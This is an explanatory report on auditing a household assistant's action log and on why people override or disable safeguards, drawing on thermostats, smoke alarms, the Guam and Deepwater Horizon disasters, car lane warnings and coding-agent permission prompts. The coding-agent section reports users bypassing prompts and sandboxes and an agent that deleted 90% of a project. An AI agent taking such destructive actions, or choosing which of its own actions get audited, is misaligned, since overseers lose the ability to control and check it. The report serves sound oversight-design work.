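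Better displays help people look things up. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard that shows each of several agents as a worker at a desk in a cartoon office, with a live feed, a timeline and previews of its files. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, such as which files they had produced. With AgentGUI they took 90 seconds per question and were 93% accurate, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. But these participants knew from the questions what to look for, while someone checking the aquarium answer has to realise by herself that the youth price is worth checking.

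Software can handle some checks before a person gets involved. AgentGUI includes a model that turns a task into a list of criteria, inspects the agent's files and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. In a test with 15 required files, one such check raised the completion rate of a small agent from 44% to 78%. The test measured only whether the files existed, so a person or another program would still have to judge their contents.

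### How many actions to audit

The assistant acts about 15,600 times a year, so the resident can check only a sample. If a share p of the actions is bad and she recognises a bad one with probability d when she sees it, the chance that n random checks will reveal at least one is:

P(find at least one) = 1 − (1 − p × d)^n

If 1% of actions are bad and she recognises all of them, 300 checks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one. If she recognises only half, the chance falls to 78%, and she would need almost 600 checks for 95%. Recognising half is realistic, since participants in the last of the three trace studies found 13 of 24 wrong answers.

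If a reviewer checks 300 actions and finds no bad ones, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all actions are bad. If she recognises only half of the bad actions she checks, she can be equally confident only that fewer than 2% are bad.

Checking also takes time. People in that study spent an average of 221 seconds on each answer with the new interface. At that rate, 300 checks would take more than 18 hours. A heating change is much quicker to check than the price of an aquarium pass, but carefully auditing complicated tasks takes a lot of work.

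The 300 actions she checks must come from the whole year. One full week of the log also contains 300 actions, but if a faulty update caused all the bad actions in a single week, she would have only a one in 52 chance of picking that week. She should also draw part of the sample from her bank statement, in case the log omits an order.

### When to sample by risk

Random sampling works well for estimating how often the assistant makes mistakes, but is inefficient for finding rare and serious ones. According to Anthropic, only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible. If the same share applies to the household's assistant, about 125 of its 15,600 yearly actions are irreversible, and a random sample of 300 would include two or three.

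The resident would do better to check all 125 and choose the other 175 at random from the rest. Sampling by risk makes sense when the riskier actions are easy to identify in advance and an error among them would do much more harm. She might also check more actions after a software update or a change to a standing rule. She still needs the random sample because she may misjudge which actions are risky. For example, a list of irreversible actions would not include four unnecessary water filters.

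She can't estimate the overall error rate directly from a sample chosen this way. Suppose she finds four bad actions among the 125 irreversible ones and one among the other 175. Five out of 300 is 1.7%, but this gives far too much weight to the irreversible actions. One bad action in 175 suggests about 88 among the 15,475 reversible actions, so the better estimate is 92 bad actions in the whole year, or 0.6%. That estimate is still very uncertain, because 88 of the 92 are extrapolated from a single case.

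### Getting people to open the dashboard

These dashboards help only if somebody looks at them. For *Kids, Cats, and Control* (2023), Abbott, Dev and colleagues gave eight households smart devices, including lights, a camera, an alarm system and motion sensors. A tablet dashboard showed the status of every device on one screen and let people control or disconnect devices. The researchers interviewed one participant from each household every week for five weeks, during which use of the dashboard declined.

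Participants had to log in to the tablet and enter a web address to see the dashboard, which may explain part of the decline. The novelty may also have worn off, and people have little reason to keep opening a screen that shows nothing wrong. Participants valued having all their devices in one place, but they wanted notifications about faults too. Eight households are too few to show how fast interest fades elsewhere. Use might fall faster in an ordinary home, though, because the researchers had chosen people who were already interested in such devices, and the weekly interviews reminded them of the system.

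The resident is therefore more likely to review the log if the hub sends her a small part of it. Every Sunday, she could get that week's irreversible actions, usually two or three, and three others picked at random. The hub should choose them, since the assistant shouldn't select which of its own actions she checks. She would see 156 random actions a year. If 1% of the assistant's actions were bad, she would have a 79% chance of finding at least one among these within the year, or 54% if she recognised only half of the bad actions she saw.

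## Home devices: why residents override, silence or disconnect them

When the bedroom is too hot or an alarm goes off during dinner, residents turn a dial, press a button or take out a battery. Some of these overrides correct the system and leave it working. Others remove a protection, and so can a correction that nobody reverses. Much of the evidence on how this happens comes from thermostats, because many of them record the changes people make.

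### Thermostats that learn from corrections

The Nest, released in October 2011, was the first mass-market thermostat in the US to learn from its owners' behaviour. For *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, Yang and Newman interviewed 23 people in 2012 from 19 households that had bought a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks.

The Nest thermostat built a heating and cooling schedule from the temperature changes people made, but it couldn't distinguish routine changes from one-off ones. One man turned the temperature down for his pregnant daughter, who was visiting and disliked the heat, and the thermostat began repeating the change every day. "I feel like I've lost control over it," he said. He had been satisfied with the Nest in February, but by August he was thinking of removing it.

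A second feature, Auto-Away, switched to an energy-saving temperature when the thermostat had detected no movement for about two hours. One afternoon it did this while a participant was working at home, and the room warmed to about 27°C. He turned the temperature back down and switched Auto-Away off. He then walked past the thermostat once an hour for six hours to make sure it detected him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted turning Auto-Away off but left it off because he expected the same error to happen again.

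Other participants couldn't tell what their corrections were teaching the thermostat. One had often pressed it to show he was home, and when Auto-Away stopped turning on, he suspected he had pressed it too often. Months later he decided that the thermostat was badly placed to detect movement. Another erased the learned schedule and started again, limiting himself to three adjustments a day.

Nine participants, many of whom had regular routines, said the Nest remembered their settings well enough, but eight said its learning did not work well. Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as an exception, for example with a "just for tonight" button. They didn't test the idea, and they point out that people may not know at the time whether a change is exceptional. Their participants were mostly well-off men with technical skills, and they used the first version of the product. The study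 is therefore better evidence that these problems can occur than of how common they are.

### How often people override a schedule

Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, measured overrides in 2,133 Ontario homes with Ecobee thermostats. Electricity there costs most between 11 a.m. and 5 p.m. on summer weekdays. In August 2019 Ecobee invited a random 1,319 of the homes to install an update that could cool the house before the expensive hours and let it get warmer during them. Users could set the feature's strength from 1 (off) to 5, with 4 as the default.

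About 80% of the invited households accepted the update, but only 367 ended up with the pricing feature on. Many of the others did not enter their electricity company and tariff, which the feature needed.

During the expensive hours, the feature raised the target temperature by an average of 0.9°C, and the air conditioner ran for about 44 minutes less, a reduction of 88%. Average discomfort, which the researchers counted only when somebody was moving about in the house, rose by just over 0.1°C. Nearly all of that increase was in the third of homes where people were usually in during the day.

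Households overrode their thermostats during the expensive hours on about 5% of summer days. The rate was above 6% on days hotter than 27°C and 2.8% on days that stayed below 21°C. About three-quarters of the households overrode them at least once. These figures cover the whole sample, most of which never had the pricing feature, so they mainly show how often people correct their own schedules.

Discomfort usually rose quickly just before an override. Movement in the house also increased sharply, which suggests that some people had just come home to warm rooms. An override cancelled the feature's savings for that day, but overrides were too rare to reduce total savings much. Few households later weakened the feature or turned it off.

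Blonz and colleagues argue that this reflects more than people sticking with a default. They reason that overriding a thermostat is easy and people do it when they are uncomfortable, so those who leave it alone are presumably content. This argument is convincing for the temperature but less so for the strength setting, because someone can turn the temperature down every hot afternoon without remembering that the strength setting exists. The feature also saved only 22 to 29 Canadian cents a day, so people had little reason to look into how it works.

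### How a short correction becomes permanent

Changing a thermostat's temperature by hand usually starts a hold, which keeps the new temperature and suspends the schedule. The hold's default length determines how much automation a single correction switches off. Ecobee's holds end by default at the next scheduled temperature, but users can make them indefinite.

Suppose the resident of the household with the assistant raises the heating from 20 to 22 degrees at seven because she wants a warmer evening. If the new setting ends when the night schedule starts at eleven, it lasts four hours. If it lasts until she cancels it, the house also stays at 22 degrees overnight and while everyone is out, possibly all winter.

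The share of time that the heating spends off its schedule is:

share off schedule = length of hold / (time on schedule between holds + length of hold)

If a resident corrects her thermostat after every 20 days on the schedule, four-hour holds take the heating off schedule 0.8% of the time. If holds are indefinite and she takes an average of ten days to notice each one, the heating is off schedule 33% of the time. She also makes a third fewer corrections with indefinite holds, because she has no schedule to correct during a hold. A designer who counted only her corrections would conclude that she was happier with the automation.

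To isolate reactions to the pricing feature, Blonz and colleagues counted an override in the Ontario figures only if no hold was already in place at 10 a.m. This limits the figures, because a household on an indefinite hold since June would have been recorded as having no overrides in July. Before the experiment, the thermostats were on hold for an average of about a third of daytime hours. Short corrections may account for part of this, but some homes had probably been on hold for days or weeks.

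Many people probably keep the manufacturer's hold length, judging by how they treat other settings. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, Méndez, Meier and colleagues analysed records from 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025. In 63.4% of the homes, people used only the three factory schedules ("Home", "Sleep" and "Away"), with little difference in temperature between them. As a group, these households showed no change in settings over the years, even in 2020, when the pandemic kept people at home. Another 29.5% added their own schedules, with names such as "movie time" and "peak cost".

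The researchers conclude that the larger group set up the thermostat once and never returned to its settings. But they studied schedules, not holds or overrides, so some of these households may have corrected the temperature by hand every day. Others may have liked the factory settings.

A short default hold can also cause trouble. One Nest user complained that the thermostat changed a temperature chosen for the evening: "Don't turn it back to something else." Someone who has to repeat a correction every two hours may switch to an indefinite hold. The thermostat could show "22 degrees until 23:00" and let the resident extend the time with one tap. An indefinite hold could remain a separate option, with a reminder after a week.

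### Why smart thermostats saved less than engineers predicted

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two field experiments with 1,385 Californian households that had volunteered for a smart thermostat. A random group got one installed for free, and the rest kept their old thermostats. Engineering estimates predicted that the new thermostats would cut total electricity use by 1.3% and gas use by 4.0%. Over 18 months, the researchers found no statistically significant effect on either, and their best estimates were increases of 2.3% for electricity and 4.2% for gas.

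The simplest engineering models compare a perfectly programmed smart thermostat with an old one that stays at the same temperature all day. Both assumptions exaggerate the savings. A person with an old thermostat may already turn it down at bedtime, in which case a schedule that does the same saves nothing. A person with a smart thermostat may override the schedule. People in the experiments often did, and on the whole their overrides used more energy than the scheduled temperatures would have.

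Convenient controls may also encourage overrides. One of Yang and Newman's participants kept a tablet beside his bed so that he could turn up the heating if he woke up cold. With an old thermostat, he would have had to get up, and might sometimes have reached for a blanket instead.

The evidence that overrides were the cause is weaker than the evidence that the thermostats saved no energy. Households received smart thermostats at random, but they chose how often to override them. Those that did so often may have differed in other ways, such as having draughtier houses or someone at home all day. Brandon and colleagues found that some types of user saved energy, which fits their explanation but doesn't prove it.

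The Ontario experiment had a more favourable result, but its households had already owned smart thermostats for at least a year, so it measured only the effect of adding one feature. They also paid more for electricity at certain hours, which gave them a reason to accept a warmer house. Overrides appear to matter more when an electricity company adjusts people's thermostats directly. Méndez and colleagues cite earlier research in which overrides cancelled nearly half of the potential reduction in demand under such programmes, and the size of the imposed change helped predict when people would override it.

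Each of these overrides is a loss for an electricity company, even though it worked as intended for the person in the cold bedroom. A high override rate shows that residents often reject the schedule, but a designer still has to find out whether the schedule or the residents' behavior should change.

### How the wording of a message affects resistance

People sometimes resist an automated change because they dislike being told what to do, even if they find the temperature acceptable. Psychologists call this urge to reassert one's freedom "reactance". The man who had lost control of his Nest seems to have felt it, and another participant called the thermostat "arrogant".

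In an online experiment, participants set up a hypothetical smart thermostat and read notifications about changes to its setting. Their reactance increased when the language was more commanding, when the new temperature was further from what they preferred, and when the message gave no reason.

When the thermostat's workings were transparent, participants felt less reactance to a temperature outside their preferences and were more willing to accept it. "Temperature set to 26. Do not adjust" would therefore be a poor message for the household assistant to send. A better one would be "Cooling to 26 instead of 24 until 17:00, because electricity costs twice as much until then. You can change this." The resident can also see from this message when the change will end, so she may decide to wait.

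Participants in the experiment did not have to sit in a warm room. People who accept a temperature on a screen may still override it after an hour of discomfort, and the Ontario data suggest that discomfort is a large part of why people override. A wrong explanation is also unlikely to help. For example, the message "Nobody is home" would only have annoyed the man whose Nest let the room heat up while he was working in it.

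### Smoke alarms and the missing battery

Silencing a smoke alarm can be far more dangerous than overriding a thermostat by mistake, which may waste some energy, but the reason for doing it is often just as ordinary. As with leak sensors, most alarms near a kitchen are likely to be false, because fires are rare and cooking is frequent.

The type of sensor in a smoke alarm affects how often cooking sets it off. Ionisation alarms are good at detecting the very small particles from a fast, flaming fire. Frying and toasting produce similar particles, so these alarms tend to react to cooking more than photoelectric alarms, which use light to detect the larger particles from a smouldering fire. Residents can often reduce false alarms by moving the alarm further from the cooker or switching to a photoelectric one.

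Residents who take the battery out of a smoke alarm to stop false alarms also stop the real ones. A hush button silences the alarm for only a few minutes, like the leak sensor's pause button, but a removed battery works like an indefinite hold because it stays out until somebody remembers to put it back. If a family takes it out on Friday to keep the alarm quiet while they fry fish and puts it back on Monday, they sleep for three nights without that alarm.

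Feeling the temperature reminds people of a thermostat left on indefinite hold, but they get no such reminder of a smoke alarm without a battery. The hush button should therefore be easier to reach than the battery, but harder to trigger by accident than the wave gesture that silenced the recalled Nest alarm.

### Homes that act on a warning

Some homes can respond to a hazard as well as warn about it, for example by closing the windows when there is gas outside. Henkel, Haesler and colleagues studied how much of this automation people want in *The House That Saves Me?* (2025). They put 48 participants, mostly students, in a small experimental house with motorised windows, a motorised sliding door and a smart speaker. While the participants sorted coloured cubes, the house gave four simulated warnings: a gas leak nearby, intense heat, a power cut and dry soil in a flower pot.

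Each participant experienced one of three levels of automation.

| Level | What the house did after the warning | What the participant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Recommended actions if the participant pressed a button | Carry them out by hand |
| Medium | Announced its actions after a button press, then waited 30 seconds | Cancel during the wait |
| High | Explained the danger and began to act at once | Stop or undo the actions |

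Participants wanted more automation in dangerous situations than in everyday life. Even so, 37 of the 48 did not want the house to act completely by itself during a warning.

The effect of automation on people's sense of control depended on the situation. During the gas leak, those whose house acted at once felt more in control than those who had the 30-second wait. The heat warning had the opposite result. The house responded by opening the door and all the windows, and several participants pressed the button to stop or reverse this. Follow-up interviews with 16 people, four of them from the first study, help explain why. Some thought that open windows would let more heat in, and one worried about burglars. People seem to feel in control when a house does what they would have done, and to need time to object when it doesn't.

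Most interviewees expected to feel uneasy or annoyed if the system responded to a false alarm, and some said they would trust it less. One of them had lived in a student residence where automatic shutters woke him at six every morning. Another interviewee disagreed, saying that an unnecessary response would make her feel safer because it would show that the system was ready to protect her.

People were more tolerant of mistakes that do little damage, such as switching on the lights, than of a sprinkler going off or an unnecessary call to the emergency services. They also wanted different amounts of time to cancel different actions:

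| Suspected hazard | Automatic action | Median waiting time people wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | Close the windows | 7.5 seconds |
| Poor air quality | Turn on the air conditioning | 1 minute |
| Fire | Turn on the sprinklers | 2 minutes |
| Poor air quality | Buy a new air filter | 24 hours |

People disagreed most clearly about the sprinklers. Some wanted them to turn on immediately, while others wanted a delay of up to 15 minutes to prevent water damage, which is a long time if the fire is real. The median delay doesn't show this disagreement, so each household should choose its own delay when it installs the system, with advice on how fast a fire spreads.

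When asked for a general preference, eight of the 16 participants chose a house that acts unless someone cancels, five chose one that asks first, and three couldn't decide. One who preferred automatic action pointed out that he might be unconscious on the floor. Another participant suggested the house should ask when he was home but act without asking if he was away and the danger was urgent.

Automatically undoing a response to a false alarm can be dangerous. One participant thought that the house should undo its actions when it detected a mistake, until he realised that it might open the doors in the middle of the night. He suggested allowing automatic reversal only within an hour of the original action. Asking the resident first would be safer, since leaving a window closed until they answer rarely does harm.

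These preferences can guide first settings, but they don't show how people would behave after months of false alarms, because the interviewees had only watched videos of the house and imagined its mistakes. The man who abandoned Auto-Away after one failure had also been willing to try it.

### Who controls a shared home

An override by one resident affects everyone else in the house. The person who installs the system often has more control over it than the others because they set the rules and understand how it works. In 18 of the 19 Nest households, the main user was a man, usually the one who had bought and installed the thermostat. One of them entered the schedule by hand so that the Nest wouldn't learn from his family's adjustments, which he considered wasteful. His family could still turn the dial, but their adjustments no longer influenced the schedule.

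In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019), Zeng and Roesner tested whether better controls would help people share a home system. They built a phone app and gave it to seven households of couples, families and flatmates near Seattle for about a month. The app could limit each person to certain devices, or allow control only from inside the house. Someone without permission could ask for it through the app. Notifications showed which device had changed and, where possible, who or what had changed it.

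Most households tried restricting access for a few days and then gave everyone full access. Only one group of flatmates kept any restrictions. These stopped them from switching each other's bedroom lights, which none of them ever tried to do. People said they trusted each other. They also liked being able to turn off forgotten lights remotely, and the restrictions made that harder. In one family, the parents were interested in controls for their children but found them complicated to set up.

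A few people wanted to limit who could change the system itself. One woman gave her husband child-level access because he had accidentally connected some devices several times. He could still use the devices but couldn't change the rules or rearrange the rooms. Many products combine these two permissions, although anyone in the house may need to override an action and fewer people need to change how the system works from then on.

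Notifications were more popular than restrictions. Fourteen of the 19 participants left them on for every device, and four used a mixture of settings. Participants used notifications to check on doors and windows, or to confirm that the lights had come on as planned. But the notifications they left on were not always useful. One participant received four each time somebody came through the front door, because the doorbell and the door sensor both reported it. People in small flats didn't need a notification when someone came in, because they could already hear who it was.

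Some people in a home never get the app. One mother wanted to limit what her nanny could do from outside the house, but never got round to adding her. Another let her mother-in-law control devices through a smart speaker, which bypassed the app's restrictions and left her without notifications. Zeng and Roesner suggest giving basic control to anyone physically near a device, as a light switch does. This makes sense for stopping an action or closing a water valve, but it would be a bad way to approve an action, as an interviewee in the Henkel study realised when he imagined his seven-year-old son giving consent.

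### When switching off a log protects someone

Device notifications, like action logs, can reveal what people are doing. Zeng and Roesner cite earlier research in which some people did not know that cameras were automatically notifying their landlord, and others felt watched because household members could follow their behaviour in the system's logs. A tenant who disconnects such a camera removes an oversight channel, but she does so to protect herself from her landlord's monitoring.

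Nobody in the Seattle trial said that the notifications affected their privacy. This is weak evidence about other homes, since the researchers chose households that got along, and the app sent no notifications about cameras or voice assistants. One participant used notifications to check whether anyone was entering her bedroom, which shows how much they can reveal even among friends.

The same log can help or harm someone with an abusive partner. If it records when the front door opens, the partner can track when the victim leaves, and the victim is safer with it off. But abusers also use smart homes to harass people remotely and then blame the automation. If the heating shuts off at three every morning, a log entry reading "Changed from Daniel's phone" proves that the schedule wasn't the cause.

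A system can reduce this conflict by keeping records of commands separate from records of movement. It can record who changed the heating without recording who walked down the hall, and it can let each resident turn off the record of her own movements.

The usual advice to notify everyone when a log is turned off can also backfire here. A notification is helpful if the assistant has stopped recording its purchases, but it could endanger a woman by alerting her partner that she no longer wants to be tracked. Zeng and Roesner acknowledge that their app would not stop an abuser with administrator rights from locking a victim out. No settings can fully protect a victim whose abuser owns the account, so she may need controls that work without it, such as a physical switch on a camera or a key for the door.

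### Telling a correction from a lost protection

Designers often count all overrides together, so turning up the thermostat for an evening counts the same as removing a smoke alarm's battery. It is more useful to separate overrides by whether the system will still respond the next time it is needed. An override that leaves the system able to respond is a correction, but one that doesn't takes away someone's protection, and the designer needs to know who is affected.

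| What the resident does | What happens next time | How it ends | Kind of override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the heating until 23:00 | The schedule runs as usual | By itself | Correction |
| Cancels the opening of windows in a heatwave | The house still responds to gas or fire | At once | Correction |
| Raises the heating with an indefinite hold | The heating ignores an empty house | When somebody notices | Correction that became disuse |
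| Switches off Auto-Away after one mistake | The air conditioning runs in an empty house | When she trusts it again | Lost saving |
| Takes the battery out of a smoke alarm | That alarm stays silent in a fire | When somebody replaces it | Lost protection for everyone at home |
| Disconnects a camera that alerts the landlord | The landlord gets no alert | When she reconnects it | Protection from surveillance |

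Repeated corrections may show that a setting needs to change. If a resident turns the heating up at seven on most evenings, the assistant can offer to change the schedule, and she can say whether this is a habit or just a cold week. If a smoke alarm is disconnected, the assistant should respond the first time, because waiting for a pattern would leave the household without an alarm for several nights. It should tell the people who depend on the alarm that it is off and ask what went wrong. If they answer, "It goes off whenever we cook", the family needs to move or replace the alarm, since a reminder to put the battery back won't stop it going off the next time they cook.

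## Why operators, drivers and developers switch off safeguards, and what prevents it

At work, the people who switch off a safeguard are often not the people it protects, who may never learn that it is off. By contrast, a family that takes the battery out of its smoke alarm mostly endangers itself.

### The altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 flew into a hill about three miles from Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's radar had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts air traffic controllers when an aeroplane is too low or about to be, so that they can warn the crew. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which ran the system, had intentionally inhibited it, according to *Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

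Guam's minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) had been producing large numbers of nuisance alerts. The NTSB's *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997) records that staff at Guam, the regional office and the FAA's technical centre reportedly agreed to restrict it to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out. The ring covered 3.6% of the area within 55 nautical miles and excluded aeroplanes about to land. The restriction was supposed to last only until somebody found a better solution. It took effect in February 1995 and was still in force 30 months later, when flight 801 crashed.

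The FAA had two good opportunities to notice the restriction. A July 1995 evaluation of the facility reported that the warning was operating but inhibited, and in April 1996 new software went into service with the same restriction copied into it. The original agreement left no documentation, and nobody could later find the notice to pilots that the evaluation mentioned.

A working system would have sounded about 64 seconds before the crash. The investigators, whose findings the FAA (2022) has republished, judged this long enough for the approach controller to call the tower, the tower to warn the crew and the crew to avoid the hill. The warning might still have failed, because the captain had not reacted properly to a callout from the cockpit's ground-proximity system or to the first officer's call to abandon the landing. The investigators named the crew's errors as the probable cause and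 the inhibited warning as a contributing factor.

### Gas alarms on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, gas surged up from a well off Louisiana and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) describes two protections that the crew had switched off beforehand.

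Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified that the crew routinely kept a number of gas detectors in "inhibited" mode, in which they reported gas to the control panel without sounding an alarm. He said managers did not want false alarms to wake people "at three o'clock in the morning" (Claims Journal, 2010).

gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, an article in a shipping publication, defends the practice. It says that an inhibited alarm still sounded for the people on watch and only stopped waking everyone else automatically, which was reasonable on a rig with two people on the bridge and others monitoring alarms elsewhere. This conflicts with the testimony that no alarm would sound. Either way, the bridge did receive several gas alarms that night. The officer on watch could have sounded the general alarm and shut down the engines, which may have ignited the gas. She did neither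 at first, and nobody had trained her in when to shut the engines down. The sleeping crew depended on her decision, since the general alarm worked only if someone activated it by hand.

The other protection was on the control panel for the blowout preventer, the device that seals a well in an emergency. Air pressure kept gas away from the panel's electrical parts, and the power cut out if the pressure dropped. Opening the panel's doors triggered the cut-out, and people then had to clear and restart the panel. The crew bypassed the cut-out, and a colleague told the chief electrician that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the company's whole fleet did the same. Investigators couldn't establish exactly what ignited the gas, so nobody knows whether this bypass contributed.

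The cut-out responded to a real drop in pressure, but the crew bypassed it because it stopped their work. The rig's owner, Transocean, allowed both practices, so it would be misleading to treat them as lapses by individual workers.

### Which warnings drivers leave on

Cars provide better statistics, because researchers can check the settings of thousands of them. Observers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, checked cars brought to dealerships for service. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that only 51% of 983 vehicles had their lane systems switched on, while other crash-avoidance systems were on in at least 90%. A lane system warns a driver who drifts out of the lane, or steers the car back. The warnings can be frequent in ordinary driving, for example when somebody changes lanes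 without signalling, whereas collision warnings are rare.

In *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024) repeated the exercise near Washington, DC, in 2023 with cars from six manufacturers.

| System | Vehicles checked | Switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 293 | 93% |
| Lane warning or steering | 2,384 | 87% |
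| Speed warning, with or without sound | 1,214 | 70% |
| Sound for the speed warning, where available | 763 | 14% |

The survey covered only systems that keep their last setting when the driver restarts the car. Many newer cars turn emergency braking back on at each start or don't let drivers switch it off at all.

The IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* credits carmakers with largely solving the problem of annoying lane alerts. The improvement is probably real, because use of the systems rose at three of the four manufacturers that appeared in both surveys and was already near 100% at the fourth. But the overall increase from 51% to 87% overstates the improvement, because about two-thirds of the newer sample came from Mazda and Volvo, whose drivers mostly leave the systems on. Use still ranged from 56% to 99% across manufacturers.

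In a survey that Cox and colleagues cite, over 60% of drivers said they would be open to keeping an audible speed warning on, yet the sound was on in only 14% of the cars that had it. Some owners may never have changed the factory setting, which was off on one 2017 Mazda model. Earlier research estimated that widespread use of audible warnings would cut fatal crashes by about 5%. If the benefit were proportional to use, a rate of 14% would cut them by only 0.7%, and by less if the drivers who speed most are the least likely to leave the sound on.

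### Developers who bypass permission prompts

Coding agents interrupt people far more often than cars do. Anthropic's published figures for June 2026 show how users of its agent Claude Code responded. Of active users of the command-line version, 49.5% had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) without asking. Sixty-two percent of users had either clicked "don't ask again" for such commands or used bypass mode, which skips permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode.

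Many of the rules were hardly narrower than bypass mode. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs that can run almost any code, but it's unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run almost any code. Otherwise, about half did. Anthropic had an interest in showing that prompts work badly, but counts of settings leave less room for interpretation than a graded experiment.

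*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collects 290 reports of file damage and related flaws. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without prompts, which the paper attributes to the hundreds of prompts a session can otherwise involve. Those 80 are 28% of the total, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that began in bypass mode, but the similarity doesn't show that bypassing prompts is harmless. The reports cover 13 products and an earlier period, and a fair comparison would need the rate of harm per session, with and without prompts, for similar work.

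Some of the reports show what led people to turn off safeguards. Sandboxes blocked legitimate tasks such as running tests. The software then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these offers, people disabled the sandbox entirely. In another report, someone turned off deletion protection in the coding agent Cursor so that it could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

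### How to tell the causes apart

The operators, drivers and developers had different reasons for switching off safeguards, and a remedy for one reason may do nothing for another. A designer can look for each reason's own pattern in the usage records.

| Cause | Example | What the records would show |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance alarms | Low-altitude alerts at Guam | People switch the safeguard off soon after false alarms |
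| Interrupted work | Power cut-out on the rig's control panel | They switch it off before or during particular tasks, even though it triggers correctly |
| Uninformative prompts | A command shown without its effects | They approve safe and dangerous requests equally often and equally fast |
| Time pressure | A deadline | The same person switches it off more often on busy days |
| No temporary way to stop it | Cursor's deletion protection | They switch it off for a short job and leave it off long afterwards |
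| A decision by a supplier or manager | Bypassed panels across a fleet | Many machines have the same setting, from the first day or after a single change |

The evidence for time pressure is the weakest. Some developers in the interviews on approval prompts said they clicked through to meet deadlines, but neither the accident reports nor the surveys of settings isolate its effect.

Suppose a plant's records show that operators silenced gas detectors 200 times, 150 of them within five minutes of a false alarm. If such periods make up 2% of operating time, only about four of the 200 would fall in them by chance, so the engineers should work on the false alarms. If the 150 had instead clustered around welding jobs, the plant would need a safe way to weld near a detector.

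A survey of settings can't show when or why a driver switched a system off. If an observer at a dealership finds a lane system off, the driver may have turned it off last week after a false alarm, or two years ago for a single trip. Cox and colleagues found that a car's lane system was 2% less likely to be on for each additional 10,000 miles on the car. Drivers may have grown more annoyed over time, but the researchers saw each car only once, so the result could also reflect a difference between people who drive a lot and people who don't.

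Anthropic's figures have a similar gap. The 62% includes both people who once clicked "don't ask again" and people who have used bypass mode daily for a year. The 25% might come from a minority who always work that way or from a majority who occasionally do. Some of those sessions may have run on a computer with nothing valuable on it, where skipping the prompts is sensible. Readers could interpret the figures only if Anthropic reported what each user was doing just before switching the prompts off, how long the prompts stayed off, and what the agent could damage while they were off.

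Even records like these can only suggest why people switch a safeguard off. A supplier could test one explanation by giving a random half of its users a "pause for two hours" button. If fewer people in that half switched the safeguard off permanently than in the other half, then many users had been doing so because they had no way to pause it.

### Making the safeguard less annoying

At Guam, the FAA restored the warning on 23 August 1997, 17 days after the crash, by adjusting its settings to produce fewer unnecessary alerts. Engineers could probably have done this during the 30 months when the warning was off, although the crash gave the job a priority it had lacked. The restored warning was useful even though it still produced an average of 18 nuisance alarms a day, or one every 80 minutes, according to the NTSB chronology. The FAA was working to reduce them.

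The car surveys contain most of the measured effects of design on whether people keep a safeguard on.

| Design | Difference in use | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Lane warning by vibration instead of sound | 54% on, against 46% | A 2016 sample |
| Lane system that steers as well as warns | 54% more likely to be on | Only 22 cars had a warning alone |
| Off switch in a menu instead of on a button | 15% more likely to be on | Drivers did not get the designs at random |
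| Button that turns the system off for one trip only | 100% on, against 99% | Mazda only, where nearly everyone left it on |

Vibration bothers people less than a beep, and passengers can't hear it. In an earlier field study that Cox and colleagues cite, drivers who could choose preferred a vibrating seat to a beep by nine to one. The IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* suggests that systems that detect distraction could also start with a vibration and add sound only after repeated signs of inattention or when there is clear danger. That would reserve sound, the more intrusive signal, for the few cases that need it, but the suggestion is an extrapolation from lane warnings.

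Putting the off switch in a menu makes drivers put up with more annoyance before they turn a system off, but does nothing to reduce the annoyance. It can also backfire, because a driver who turns the system off during roadworks has to go through the same menu to turn it back on and may never bother. It would be better to require several steps to switch the system off but only one to switch it on.

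For coding agents, reducing false alarms means prompting less often about harmless commands. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's customers, that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Before the automated reviewer existed, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro had begun building his own, which approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. His colleagues hated the prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous. Anthropic chose satisfied customers for the article, and its figures on bypass mode predate the new default, so they can't show whether fewer people now use that mode.

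### Exceptions that end, and that cover less

The people who agreed to the restriction at Guam meant it to be temporary, but nothing made it expire. If the software had lifted it every 30 days unless someone renewed it, keeping it in place until the crash would have taken about 30 renewals, each recorded with a name and a date. Renewals can become as automatic as clicking "Allow", so after the second or third, the request should go to someone outside the facility, who hasn't had to listen to the alerts.

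On the rig, the crew could have silenced selected detectors from ten at night until six in the morning, while every alarm still sounded on the bridge. The silence would have ended automatically each morning. Sleeping people would still have been at risk during those hours, so the silence should have ended immediately if a second detector reported gas. Nobody has measured how well timed silences like this work in control rooms. Mazda's one-trip button is the closest comparison in the car survey, but almost all Mazda drivers kept their lane systems on with either kind of button, and the observers couldn't see how often drivers had used the temporary one.

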